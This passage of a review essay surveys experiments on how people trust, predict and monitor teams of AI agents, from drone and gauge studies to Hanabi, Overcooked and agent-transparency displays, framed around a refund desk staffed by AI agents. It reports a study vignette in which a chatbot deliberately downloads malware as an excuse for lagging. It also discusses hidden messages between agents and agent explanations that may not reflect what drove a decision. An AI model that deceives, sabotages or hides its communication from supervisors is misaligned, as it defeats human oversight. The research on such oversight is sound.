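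Lopez and colleagues concluded that a single voice encouraged system-wide trust and that four voices encouraged component-specific trust, because only students with one assistant changed their ratings of the reliable rooms. But those ratings went up, whereas in the gauge experiments system-wide trust meant that a faulty aid lowered trust in the others. Neither group showed system-wide trust by that definition. The experiment can't establish that separate voices keep a loss of trust from spreading, because the loss didn't spread even with one voice.

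Students with one assistant arguably had better-calibrated trust than students with four, who rated their trust in the three reliable rooms at only 42 out of 100 even though those rooms never failed.

Trust in the reliable rooms may have risen because of contrast, since a reliable aid can look better beside an unreliable one. Lopez and colleagues mention an earlier study with a similar effect. They also consider that students may have been learning how good the reliable rooms were, though they favour system-wide trust as the explanation. Learning is plausible given how much experience the students gained. They delegated each room only about four times in the first 12 trials. In the remaining 48, students with one assistant delegated each reliable room about 25 times and heard of a success every time.

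Learning doesn't fully explain the result, because students with four assistants delegated each reliable room about 17 times in those trials and their trust did not rise. Adding a group whose rooms all stayed perfect for 60 trials would help separate the effect of learning from the effect of contrast.

The number of voices did not significantly affect the pattern of use, although the averages differed in the same direction as the trust ratings. Students had no time pressure or penalty for mistakes, and they were very confident that they could set the lights themselves. A supervisor with a queue of angry customers has less freedom to take over from an agent.

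### Groups that look alike and groups that look different

People may not judge agents separately even when the agents look different. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment by Kluck and colleagues in which participants worked with four drones to identify targets. Half saw four similar drones, and half saw drones that differed in colour, size and wing shape. In both groups, distrust of one drone spread to the others. Participants who saw the differing drones probably noticed the differences but still thought of each one as just another drone.

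The fighter pilots flew some missions with a single type of drone, called either "Snake" or "Lion", and others with two of each. Mixing the types had no clear effect on the pilots' trust. This surprised Lyons, who thought the missions might not have given them enough reason to care which type they were using. At the refund desk, the label "retention agent" could help the supervisor more than a different colour would, because it relates to what the agent is likely to decide.

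Separate machines can also seem to be a single agent. *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Bejarano and colleagues in which three robots spoke at the same time, in the same voice, and called themselves "we". Participants thought a single identity controlled all three. A shop that signs every reply "Customer Care" may create the same impression.

Moore and colleagues tried the reverse and gave a single robot two identities. The robot had wheels, an arm with a gripper, and a camera for a head. Twelve participants met it as one character. Twelve others met two characters, Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole robot. For another 12, Ping controlled the head and wheels while Pong controlled the arm, and each spoke from a loudspeaker on its own part.

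The researchers programmed the arm to make mistakes. In one task, it failed to pick up one block and dropped another off the table, which didn't affect the participant's work. In another task, the participant and the robot laid blocks in a sequence, and the arm swept them all onto the floor. Participants who met Ping and Pong as separate parts could tell which character controlled what and blamed the one responsible.

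Correct blame is necessary for component-specific trust but doesn't guarantee it. Someone can blame Pong for the spilled blocks and still begin to doubt Ping. The groups were also small, and the characters followed a script that made it obvious who controlled the arm. When language-model agents pass work to one another, even a careful supervisor may not be able to tell which agent caused a mistake.

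### How trust passes from person to person

People also form opinions of agents they haven't worked with, based on what colleagues tell them. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", presents a mathematical model of this process for teams with several people and several robots.

In the model, a person keeps two running totals for each robot, one for good experiences and one for bad. Expected trust is the good total divided by the sum of both. Working with the robot adds to the good total in proportion to its successes and to the bad total in proportion to its failures.

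A person's good total also grows when they hear that a teammate trusts the robot more than they do, and their bad total grows when the teammate trusts it less. The increase is the gap between the two trust ratings, multiplied by the person's trust in the teammate and by a number for how strongly the person responds to hearsay.

Suppose a supervisor's totals for the fraud agent are 6 good and 4 bad, so their trust in it is 0.6. A colleague rates the agent at 0.2, a gap of 0.4. If the supervisor's trust in the colleague is 0.8 and their response to hearsay is 5, they add $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 1.6$ to the bad total. Their trust in the agent falls to $6/11.6$, or 0.52. If their trust in the colleague were 0.3, their trust in the agent would fall to 0.57.

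Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people who searched for threats in simulated drone images. One drone was 90 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent. In each of 15 sessions, the researchers randomly assigned one drone to each person, who checked ten locations with it. Participants then rated their own drone, shared that rating with their partner, and rated their partner's drone. Bonuses depended on the team's results, which gave partners a reason to be honest.

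On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version without hearsay had errors of 0.085 and 0.107. Some improvement was to be expected because the full model has two extra adjustable numbers per person and drone, and the researchers measured its errors on the same ratings they used to fit it. Participants also saw their partner's rating just before giving a new one of their own, which may have made hearsay more influential than it would be in ordinary work.

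The model keeps separate totals for each robot, so one robot's failure never affects trust in another. The gauge experiments suggest that this is often unrealistic. Hearsay may make distrust spread further. If a supervisor writes in a handover note that "the agents" got three refunds wrong, without naming the cost agent, the next supervisor can only lower their trust in all three agents.

### Evidence from chatbots and other AI systems

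None of these experiments used a team of language-model agents, and there seems to be no published replication with one. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025) describes trust dynamics in multi-agent systems as largely unexplored. The closest evidence comes from studies that used stories about chatbots and studies of people who used one AI or several unrelated ones.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked 720 people to read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed normal procedure. Readers then rated how likely assistants in general were to act immorally, on a seven-point scale. For chatbot assistants, the average rating was 3.93 after the malware story and 2.74 after the neutral one. For human assistants, the averages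 were 3.49 and 2.67. The effect of the malware story did not differ significantly between chatbots and humans.

In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants rated AIs in general and humans in general. The malware story still worsened opinions of AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not opinions of humans when Ezal was human. Naming the AI therefore didn't stop its behaviour from affecting the reputation of other AIs. However, participants made moral judgments about a fictional case and didn't have to decide whether to rely on another AI.

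*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) studied people who used several unrelated algorithms for different tasks. One system's poor performance made participants less willing to use the others, according to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026).

Biswas and colleagues studied 240 people who used one simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. The AI's accuracy differed between tasks. For every 10 points higher that participants rated its accuracy at the end of one task, they started the next expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. They then revised their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

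Most of the experiments with aids measured trust and use. Biswas and colleagues asked about expected accuracy, which is closer to predictability. Their participants knew that they were using one system. If a shop puts several agents behind one chat window, customers may assume that they, too, are using one system. A customer who had a good experience with the retention agent could then expect too much of the fraud agent and be slow to correct that expectation.

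## Experiments on coordinating with agents that are hard to anticipate

A person can trust an agent and still keep getting in its way, so experiments with agents that are hard to anticipate measure what the person and agent achieve together, such as a game score or the time they need to finish a task. Most of these experiments use games, where researchers can easily swap the agent and keep everything else the same.

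### Forecasts of a partner's next moves

In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a small kitchen and score by putting onions into pots and serving the soup. They can't stand on the same square, and if both try to enter one, neither moves. So it helps each player to know which way the other is about to go.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, had 87 people play with two agents, one trained by self-play and the other by fictitious co-play, in which an agent practises with a varied group of partners. Both agents appeared on screen as the same green character, but they could behave differently in the same situation. In one example, an agent is heading for the serving counter and the person is standing on the lower of two routes. The co-play agent takes the upper route, but the self-play agent takes the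 lower one anyway.

The researchers trained a separate program, the predictor, to forecast each agent's actions. It learned from recordings of the agent's games with copies of itself and with other agents of varying skill. During a game, it used the last ten steps to forecast the agent's next three actions, which the screen showed as arrows and icons. The predictor needs no access to an agent's inner workings, so researchers can use it even if the agent has no plan it could explain.

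One group of participants saw these forecasts, another saw random ones, and a third saw none. Everyone played an 80-second game with each agent in each of five kitchens. The predictor's forecasts raised scores significantly in four of the five. Random forecasts didn't help, so the improvement can't have come merely from the arrows on the screen. The forecasts made no significant difference in the fifth kitchen, Clear Division. In most pairs there, one player filled the pots and the other served, and their paths rarely crossed.

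The predictor was often wrong, especially about the self-play agent. The table gives the percentage of individual actions that it forecast correctly.

| Kitchen | Self-play agent, software partner | Self-play agent, human partner | Co-play agent, software partner | Co-play agent, human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 79% | 82% | 90% | 87% |
| Double Rings | 71% | 62% | 88% | 78% |
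| Double Counters | 74% | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| Matrix | 76% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Clear Division | 73% | 78% | 91% | 83% |

When the agents played with people, the predictor's accuracy averaged 70 per cent for the self-play agent and 80 per cent for the co-play agent. It was usually lower than with software partners, probably because people got the agents into situations that the recordings didn't cover. Scores still rose in the Matrix kitchen, even though the predictor got four in ten of the self-play agent's actions wrong there.

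People who saw the predictor's forecasts also felt better able to predict their partner's intentions, but their ratings of how efficient the cooperation was weren't clearly higher than those of people without forecasts. People who saw random forecasts, without being told they were random, liked them less but still tended to rate them 3 or 4 out of 7.

Participants switched between two agents, but no group kept the same agent throughout, so the study can't show how much switching hurt their performance. They also worked with only one agent at a time. A team of agents would need a predictor for each member, and probably new training whenever a member changed. Forecasting would be harder for language-model agents, because a player in Overcooked has only six actions to choose from, while a language-model agent's reply to a customer can take any form.

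### Equal scores, different preferences

A person can also score well with a partner they can't understand. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people to play three games of Hanabi with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules that include common human conventions. The other learned by Other-Play, the method that discourages private codes. The researchers expected people to prefer the Other-Play agent and score more with it, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners. In an earlier small trial with people, it averaged 15.8 points, compared with 9.2 for an agent trained by self-play.

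Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference. Participants still preferred SmartBot. They trusted and understood it more, and judged it a more reliable partner and a better player. Three people reached 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with the Other-Play agent, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Two of them had scored at least twice as many total points with the Other-Play agent as with SmartBot.

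Experienced players disliked the Other-Play agent most, while novices rated it and SmartBot about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide by recognising familiar situations, and that much of this knowledge is useless with an unpredictable partner. Consistent with this, more experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot but not with the Other-Play agent. However, the correlations between experience and score were 0.25 and 0.19, a difference too small to be strong evidence.

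Some players gave up on teamwork. After the Other-Play agent failed to act on several hints, one said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." Someone who reacts this way at work might stop using the agent, even if it performs well. Other-Play assumes that a partner has had similar training, whereas human Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

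Four years later, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents with 241 people. Each participant played four games with each of two agents and rated their teamwork, including how far they understood, trusted and could predict the agent. A pair's game score correlated only weakly with this rating (0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that moved at random).

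Off-belief agents, which learn to take hints literally before they add any conventions, received some of the highest ratings, so people don't object to learned agents as such. SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar ratings this time, so the strong preference found in 2021 may not be general. One possible reason is that two-thirds of the 2021 participants were experienced players.

Participants could also press a button whenever their partner made a questionable move. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent were for a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. In games between agents, even the agents that made this mistake most often did so in only about one move in a hundred. A few obvious blunders may therefore strongly influence a person's opinion of an agent, although participants' ratings also reflected everything else the agent did.

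Among the seven agents that didn't move at random, those with higher entropy in their actions got better ratings (a correlation of 0.30). This doesn't necessarily mean that people like unpredictable partners, because the entropy is measured over the whole game. An agent that hints, plays or discards as the situation requires has varied actions even if a good player could foresee each one. The researchers note that nobody wants a Hanabi partner who discards on every turn, and that people might prefer a repetitive partner in a factory.

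Neither agent in the 2021 study could explain a strange move. A language-model agent could. A good explanation might keep a person from giving up on the agent, though a persuasive but false one might lead them to dismiss a justified doubt.

### Learning when an agent fails

People don't need to foresee everything an agent does if they know when it will be wrong. Bansal and colleagues used Marvin, the simulated adviser on the assembly line, to test which kinds of error people can learn. For each object, workers either accepted Marvin's advice or pressed a button that gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting correct advice earned four cents and accepting wrong advice lost sixteen, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time.

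The researchers hired 25 workers for each version of the task. Workers earned less when the rule for Marvin's errors had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", than when it had one, such as "red squares". They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider.

Randomness in the errors mattered most when it affected every kind of object. In some versions, Marvin was wrong about 70 or 85 per cent of the objects covered by the rule and never about the others. Workers still learned when to rely on it, though more slowly. In another version, it was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects covered by the rule and 15 per cent of the rest. Workers barely improved, and only about half of them made the best choice in a typical round. They also had less reason to learn, because accepting advice on the safer objects now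 earned an average of only one cent:

$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1$$

People who understand an agent's errors can sometimes prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from a research programme on explainable AI, describes a user study in which participants fought simulated battles with an AI's help. The researchers had rigged the AI to stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the fault were better at deciding when to use the AI, and they could also position their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. Similarly, a supervisor who knows that an agent gets the warranty on gifts wrong could add a note about the rule before the agent decides.

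The researchers suggest that people may achieve more with a simple, consistent AI than with a more capable but complex and unpredictable one. Marvin's results are consistent with this, but a language-model agent's errors may not follow any rule short enough for people to learn.

### When an update breaks what people have learned

In a companion study, Bansal and colleagues found that updating an AI to a more accurate version could lower the team's performance if the new version made errors where the old one had been right. They call an update backward compatible to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old one got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) also treats the problem as staying compatible with users' expectations.

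Marvin's payments show how this can happen. Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects are small circles and 10 are large squares. The old Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. A worker who knows this accepts its advice on the other 80 objects and earns 320 cents. After an update, Marvin is right about small circles but wrong about large squares, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent. A worker who hasn't noticed still ignores its advice on small circles and accepts the rest, including ten wrong answers:

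$$70 \times 4 - 10 \times 16 = 120$$

Once the worker learns the new rule, earnings rise to 360 cents per 100 objects, 40 more than before the update. But every 100 objects handled with the old rule in mind cost 200 cents, and the worker needs 500 objects at the new rate to make up for that. The update is 87.5 per cent backward compatible, because Marvin is still right about 70 of the 80 objects it used to get right. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, as Bansal and colleagues recommend, though this may make the gain in accuracy smaller.

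### From one changing agent to several different agents

An update replaces one pattern of errors with another, whereas the refund desk has several patterns at once. Results on a single changing agent can still help us understand such a group. If the old and new Marvins share the work equally and the worker can't see which one is advising, the advice is wrong about half of the small circles and half of the large squares. The worker then earns the most, 280 cents per 100 objects, by ignoring the advice for both. If the screen shows which Marvin is advising, a worker who knows both rules can earn 340 cents.

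To earn the extra 60 cents, the worker must remember a two-part rule, "small circles from the old Marvin and large squares from the new one". People did worse with rules of that form in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Showing an agent's name can therefore help real people less than it would help someone with a perfect memory. This is an inference from experiments with one agent, and keeping track of several could be harder or easier than those experiments suggest.

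The comparison works best when agents act separately and a person deals with them one at a time. It leaves out the effort of watching several agents at once, how agents influence one another, and the spread of distrust from one agent to the next. Also, people can forget how the old version behaved after an update, but with several agents they have to keep switching between mental models.

Experiments on team composition come closer to this situation. In *Let's Think Together!* (2022), Beau Schelble and colleagues compared three-member teams with zero, one or two AI teammates. The teams played NeoCITIES, a simulation in which they allocate scarce emergency services under time pressure. Mixed and all-human teams developed a shared understanding in similar ways, and communication sped this up in both. Mixed teams benefited particularly from messages about actions and explicit statements of goals,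 which human teammates may be able to take for granted.

*I See You* describes another experiment with NeoCITIES, in which teams with several agents performed best and all-human teams did worse than mixed ones. A person can therefore be part of a successful team with several agents, but these teams may have done better because the agents were good at the task and replaced people who might have been slower. Neither experiment was designed to vary how much the agents differed from one another, so they can't show whether a person works better with two similar agents than with two different ones.

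### What a partner should announce

If goals and actions are worth communicating, it matters which messages make a partner easier to predict. Several small studies involving Delft University of Technology used Blocks World for Teams, a game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order. Players can't see one another or look into other rooms, so they coordinate by sending messages.

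Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people play once with an agent that reported its observations and actions and once with an agent that also gave reasons. The second agent might say that it was going to a room to search for an orange block. Participants agreed more strongly that they had a good idea of what the agent was doing when it gave reasons (6.1 against 5.1 on a seven-point scale). But they weren't faster, finishing in 596 seconds with reasons and 593 without. The researchers suspect that the task was too simple, because players could usually guess the reason from the action, or that reading the explanations took as much time as it saved.

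In *Influence of shared information on predictability in human-agent teams*, Nagy, Verhagen and colleagues (2021) measured predictability directly by pausing a game at set points and asking 27 people what the agent would do next.

| What the agent shared | Correct predictions | Average time steps to finish |
|---|---|---|
| What it had seen | 82% | 734 |
| Its actions | 89% | 766 |
| Both | 85% | 738 |
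| Both, with reasons | 89% | 920 |

The differences in correct predictions were not significant. Each group had only six or seven people, and even the lowest score left little room for improvement. Some participants predicted correctly before the agent had told them anything. The researchers report a positive correlation of 0.72 between efficiency and correct predictions, but they measured efficiency by the time taken, so the groups that predicted better tended to be slower. The correlation seems to be based on the four group averages, which are too few to show a real connection.

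Ratings of the agent's predictability depended more on the participants' experience. People who had used the game before rated the agent 4.4 out of 5, while people without a background in computer science rated it 3.8. However, only three participants had used the game before, and most of the others were students in their early twenties.

van der Kruk, Jorge and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Information Sharing on the Predictability of the Human*, turned the question around and measured how well an agent could anticipate 20 people. The agent gave a probability to each action a person took, and the researchers multiplied these to get the probability of the whole sequence. It averaged 43 per cent for people who announced their intentions and 0.6 per cent for people who reported only facts, such as having opened a door. Part of this gap follows from the scoring, which set a probability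 to 100 per cent whenever a message implied the action.

There is still good reason to expect messages about intentions to be more useful, because announcing a plan to deliver a certain block covers several actions in advance, whereas a message about opening a door helps only if it arrives while the person is doing it. Teams in which people announced their intentions also needed fewer moves than teams without messages, though they didn't finish significantly sooner.

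All three studies paired one person with one agent that followed a fairly simple strategy. Even so, when Nagy and colleagues piloted their experiment with two people, the agent's speed and the flow of its messages were overwhelming, so the researchers slowed the agent down and left two seconds between messages. A supervisor with three agents would have three such streams to follow, as well as any messages the agents send to one another.

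## Experiments on showing people what agents know, intend and say to each other

A supervisor who can't keep up with three agents' messages needs a display that highlights the important information. Most experiments on such displays come from military research, in which one person supervises uncrewed vehicles with help from a single planning agent. Fewer have tested displays that cover a whole group of agents or show what the agents tell one another.

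### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

Many of these experiments follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The model turns these into three levels of information that an agent should give, as Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, explain:

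- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it considers.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain these forecasts are.

At the refund desk, level 1 would show that the cost agent has the headphone request and plans to refuse it. Level 2 would add that the agent counts the thirty days from the customer's message. Level 3 might add that the agent expects a complaint and isn't sure the policy supports a refusal. Level 1 is enough for the supervisor to answer the customer on the phone, but level 2 could also help with the next customer, because the supervisor can apply the agent's rule to other requests.

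A display can skip a level. Bhaskara (2017) points out in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that when time is short, a person may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Bhaskara also describes the screen from an experiment by Stowers and colleagues, in which an agent proposed two plans for a mission and the person chose one.

| Level | Examples of what the screen showed |
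|---|---|
| 1: what | Two plans and the vehicles each would use |
| 2: why | Hawk is the fastest aircraft and Panther can avoid pedestrians; how much weight the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage |
| 3: forecast | Hawk should arrive first; how well each plan should do on time, fuel, capability and coverage |
| 3: uncertainty | Nobody knows how long the search will take; the agent assumes it will be quick |

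### Tests with planning agents

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with students who directed a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second-best alternative. Everyone completed eight missions with level 1 alone, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. The recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted.

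Students who saw only level 1 accepted about 76 per cent of the correct recommendations. Adding the agent's reasons raised this to 87 per cent, and adding uncertainty raised it to 89 per cent, though Bhaskara reports that the second increase was not significant. According to Chen and colleagues, students were also best at rejecting wrong recommendations when they saw all three levels. They took no longer to decide, and their workload did not increase. Mercado and colleagues report that trust rose with transparency, but Bhaskara interprets the results as showing that it rose only once the display included uncertainty.

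Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a display that separated forecasts from uncertainty. Students again performed best when they saw everything, but this time they took longer to decide. *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, a 2016 evaluation of an interface built on the same model, found that showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, although performance improved.

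These experiments measured whether people chose the right plan. An experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues also measured whether people could predict the agent. Participants watched a simulated robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers and answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen to it next. Each participant used four displays, which added reasons, forecasts and uncertainty one at a time.

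Chen and colleagues report that people predicted the robot's future state better when the display included forecasts than when it showed only levels 1 and 2. They also understood its reasons better and trusted it more, with no increase in workload. Also showing uncertainty brought no further benefit. People may have predicted better partly because they could read the answer off the screen, which showed the robot's own forecasts of its resources and arrival time. That would still help a supervisor if the forecasts were accurate.

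### When one more fact makes things worse

RoboLeader is an agent that acts between one person and several robots, much like the orchestrator at the refund desk. In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks, and RoboLeader sometimes recommended a new route. One version of its message contained only the recommendation. A second added a reason, such as dense fog, and a third also included the age of the information, such as one hour.

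In the first experiment, participants knew about conditions on the original route but not on the new one. When RoboLeader gave a reason for its recommendation, they chose better routes and were less likely to accept recommendations uncritically. Adding the age of the information brought performance back to about the level seen without a reason. But participants reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they performed worse. An organization that chooses displays by asking supervisors how much they trust the agents could therefore choose the wrong one.

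Chen and colleagues suggest that the age of the information was hard to interpret. An hour-old fog report could mean that the road was still dangerous or that the fog had lifted, and RoboLeader didn't explain which it had assumed. Likewise, if the supervisor at the refund desk were told that the fraud agent's evidence was six months old, they would also need to know whether the agent had given it less weight because of its age.

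In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. RoboLeader's reasons then helped little, and they seemed to harm the performance of people who had described themselves as prone to complacency. Reasons may matter less when someone can already compare the options.

### What reviews of the experiments find

Bhaskara reviewed five studies, including the four described above. Showing people an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but adding further information sometimes made it worse. Workload and response time mostly stayed the same, while results for trust and usability were inconsistent. The studies also defined transparency levels differently. "High transparency" meant a forecast in some, a statement of uncertainty in another and the age of a report in a third, so comparing levels across studies can be misleading.

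Later reviews are somewhat more positive. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), they indicate that transparency can help people use automated advice more accurately without slowing them down or increasing their workload.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret information from a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. Van de Merwe's dissertation on the same kind of system, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload.

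Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* that each decision in tests of the SAT model was independent of the ones before it. The experiments therefore can't show whether months of seeing an agent's reasons would help a supervisor learn its habits, or whether the supervisor would notice if those habits changed.

The vehicle-planning agents also gave reasons that matched their recommendations, because researchers had prepared both. If a language-model agent's stated reasons don't reflect what drove its decisions, a supervisor who uses them to learn how it decides will predict it badly, even if the display is clear.

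### Better judgement or more agreement

A display can improve people's overall accuracy simply by making them agree with an agent more often. Suppose an agent is right in 75 of 100 cases. A supervisor who accepts 60 of the 75 correct recommendations and rejects 15 of the 25 wrong ones makes the right choice 75 times. With a more persuasive display, the supervisor accepts 69 correct recommendations but rejects only 10 wrong ones. The supervisor now makes 79 right choices, but also accepts 15 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

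Psychologists therefore distinguish between sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice. In this example, most of the change is in bias. At the refund desk, where a wrong refusal may do much more harm than a delay, the second display could be worse despite its higher score.

In vehicle-management studies by Tatasciore and colleagues, more transparency made people better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but also more inclined to agree with the advice they were given. Most of the benefit came from accepting correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with more transparent displays rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling it from correct advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, which summarises these results, suggests that people may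 not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice.

The study's own experiment had a better result. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles, weighing how soon each would arrive, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could spot it. An automated adviser recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half of the missions, the display also explained how the adviser reached its recommendation, including the effects of conditions such as rain. With this information, students used the advice more accurately, made faster decisions and reported lower workload and more trust.

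About half of the students also saw whether the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This made no overall difference. When the adviser was less confident, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. Similarly, in an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, many reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was right.

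A confidence label shows people when to be careful but not what to check. If the fraud agent marks a decision as uncertain, the supervisor still has to find out whether the doubt is about the customer's history or the date of the fault. The researchers therefore expected confidence labels to work better alongside the adviser's reasoning, but they found no such interaction.

### Displays of several robots

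The SAT model describes what an agent should tell a person, but it doesn't specify how to arrange information from many agents on one screen or how to show what several people are asking those agents to do.

In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2021) studied 18 students working in pairs with nine real robots. Each pair had eight minutes to move six objects to a goal area and earned two points for each large object and one for each small one. Each student held a tablet that showed the room through its camera. They could direct one robot or a whole team by moving a virtual object or robot on the screen.

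Every pair played four games, each with a different display. The first gave no feedback. The second put labels on the robots, showing each robot's current status, an arrow for its direction, and commands from the other student. Students saw these only when they pointed the camera at the relevant robot or object. The third used the edges of the screen to show icons for all robots and objects, warnings of errors, and the other student's last three actions. It also let students mark an object they intended to move. The fourth combined the second and third.

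| What students rated | Ranking of displays, best first |
|---|---|
| Understanding the teammate's intentions | Combined, edge panels, labels, none |
| Understanding the teammate's actions | Combined, edge panels and labels tied, none |
| Understanding what the robots were doing | Labels, edge panels, combined, none |
| Clarity of information | Labels, edge panels, combined, none |
| Overall trust | Edge panels, combined, labels and none tied |

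The displays differed significantly on each of these ratings, but the researchers did not report tests between pairs of displays, so small differences in rank may mean little. Students preferred the combined display overall. It ranked first for understanding the human teammate, but below each of the two displays it combined for understanding the robots. Extra information about one member of a team may have made information about the others harder to find.

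Ratings of the system's predictability did not differ significantly ($p = 0.095$), nor did pairs' scores. Patel and colleagues suggest that pairs' improvement from game to game hid any effect on scores. With only nine pairs, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. The robots were interchangeable, so the study can't show which display would work best for agents with different objectives.

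When a swarm has hundreds of robots, even one icon per robot may be too much to display. A display can instead show only the state of the collective, such as where it is and which option it favours. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2021) compared the two kinds of display for people supervising simulated robot collectives, and concluded that the collective display was more transparent.

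That result makes sense when the members are very similar and the person directs them as a group. At the refund desk, a summary could remove the information the supervisor needs. For example, a display showing that half of borderline requests end in a refund would hide that agent A refunds 90 per cent of them and agent B only 10 per cent.

A display could instead show one entry for each kind of agent. Ten copies of the cost agent would share one entry, and the retention agent would have its own. This would work only while the copies behaved alike. If one built up a different memory, it would need a separate entry, and someone would first have to notice the change.

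### Silent messages between machines

Robots can exchange information by radio without the people around them hearing it. Williams, Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Covert Robot-Robot Communication*, ran two experiments in which people worked with robots that communicated with each other either aloud or silently. Participants found it creepy when the robots silently shared task information that people could have understood. The researchers recommend that robots communicate openly, as their human teammates expect, unless there is evidence that silence is acceptable.

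These experiments measured how people felt about the robots, not how well they could predict what the robots would do. People who feel uneasy about a silent exchange may still predict what happens next, and hearing every word may not keep them from being surprised. The effect may also be weaker with software agents, because people don't expect to overhear them.

Hiding the messages between agents can still mislead the supervisor at the refund desk. Suppose the fraud agent privately warns the retention agent about a customer, and the retention agent then refuses a refund it would normally give. The supervisor, who sees the usual instructions but not the warning, may conclude that the retention agent has become unreliable. One line on the screen noting that the refusal followed a warning from the fraud agent would explain the decision. Showing every message would bring back the excess text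 that the display was supposed to reduce.

### Showing that answers disagree

A display can also show that different agents, or repeated runs of one agent, give different answers. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people, who read one or more passages that a language model had written in response to a question. When the passages were inconsistent, readers thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. Their understanding improved more with two passages than with three.

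A lower opinion of the AI isn't necessarily a drawback. If a model gives conflicting answers, at least one is wrong or incomplete, and someone who sees only one may trust it too much. Two conflicting passages also show the reader which point to check, which a confidence label does not.

At the refund desk, the orchestrator could ask two agents for a decision and show the supervisor both. If A and B decide independently, they will disagree on 82 per cent of borderline requests:

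$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

If the two agents always agree on easy requests, any request they disagree on is borderline. Agreement is less informative, because they will also agree on 18 per cent of borderline requests. If both agents run on the same model, they may agree more often than calculated here, including when both are wrong.

People in the experiment read passages and answered questions about them, without a customer waiting on the phone. The experiment also varied the outputs they saw, but not the agents' identities. Experiments on system-wide trust suggest that a supervisor who often sees A and B disagree may also come to distrust both, even if only one is usually wrong.

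### Adjusting the amount of information

Some people need more information than others, and the same person may need less when busy. In simulations with human participants, Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, found that the effects of transparency and explanations also depended on how much the person and the agent relied on each other to do the work. In morally sensitive situations, people took on more moral responsibility when an agent explained the possible consequences of a decision. Verhagen acknowledges as a limitation that these studies mainly paired one person with one agent.

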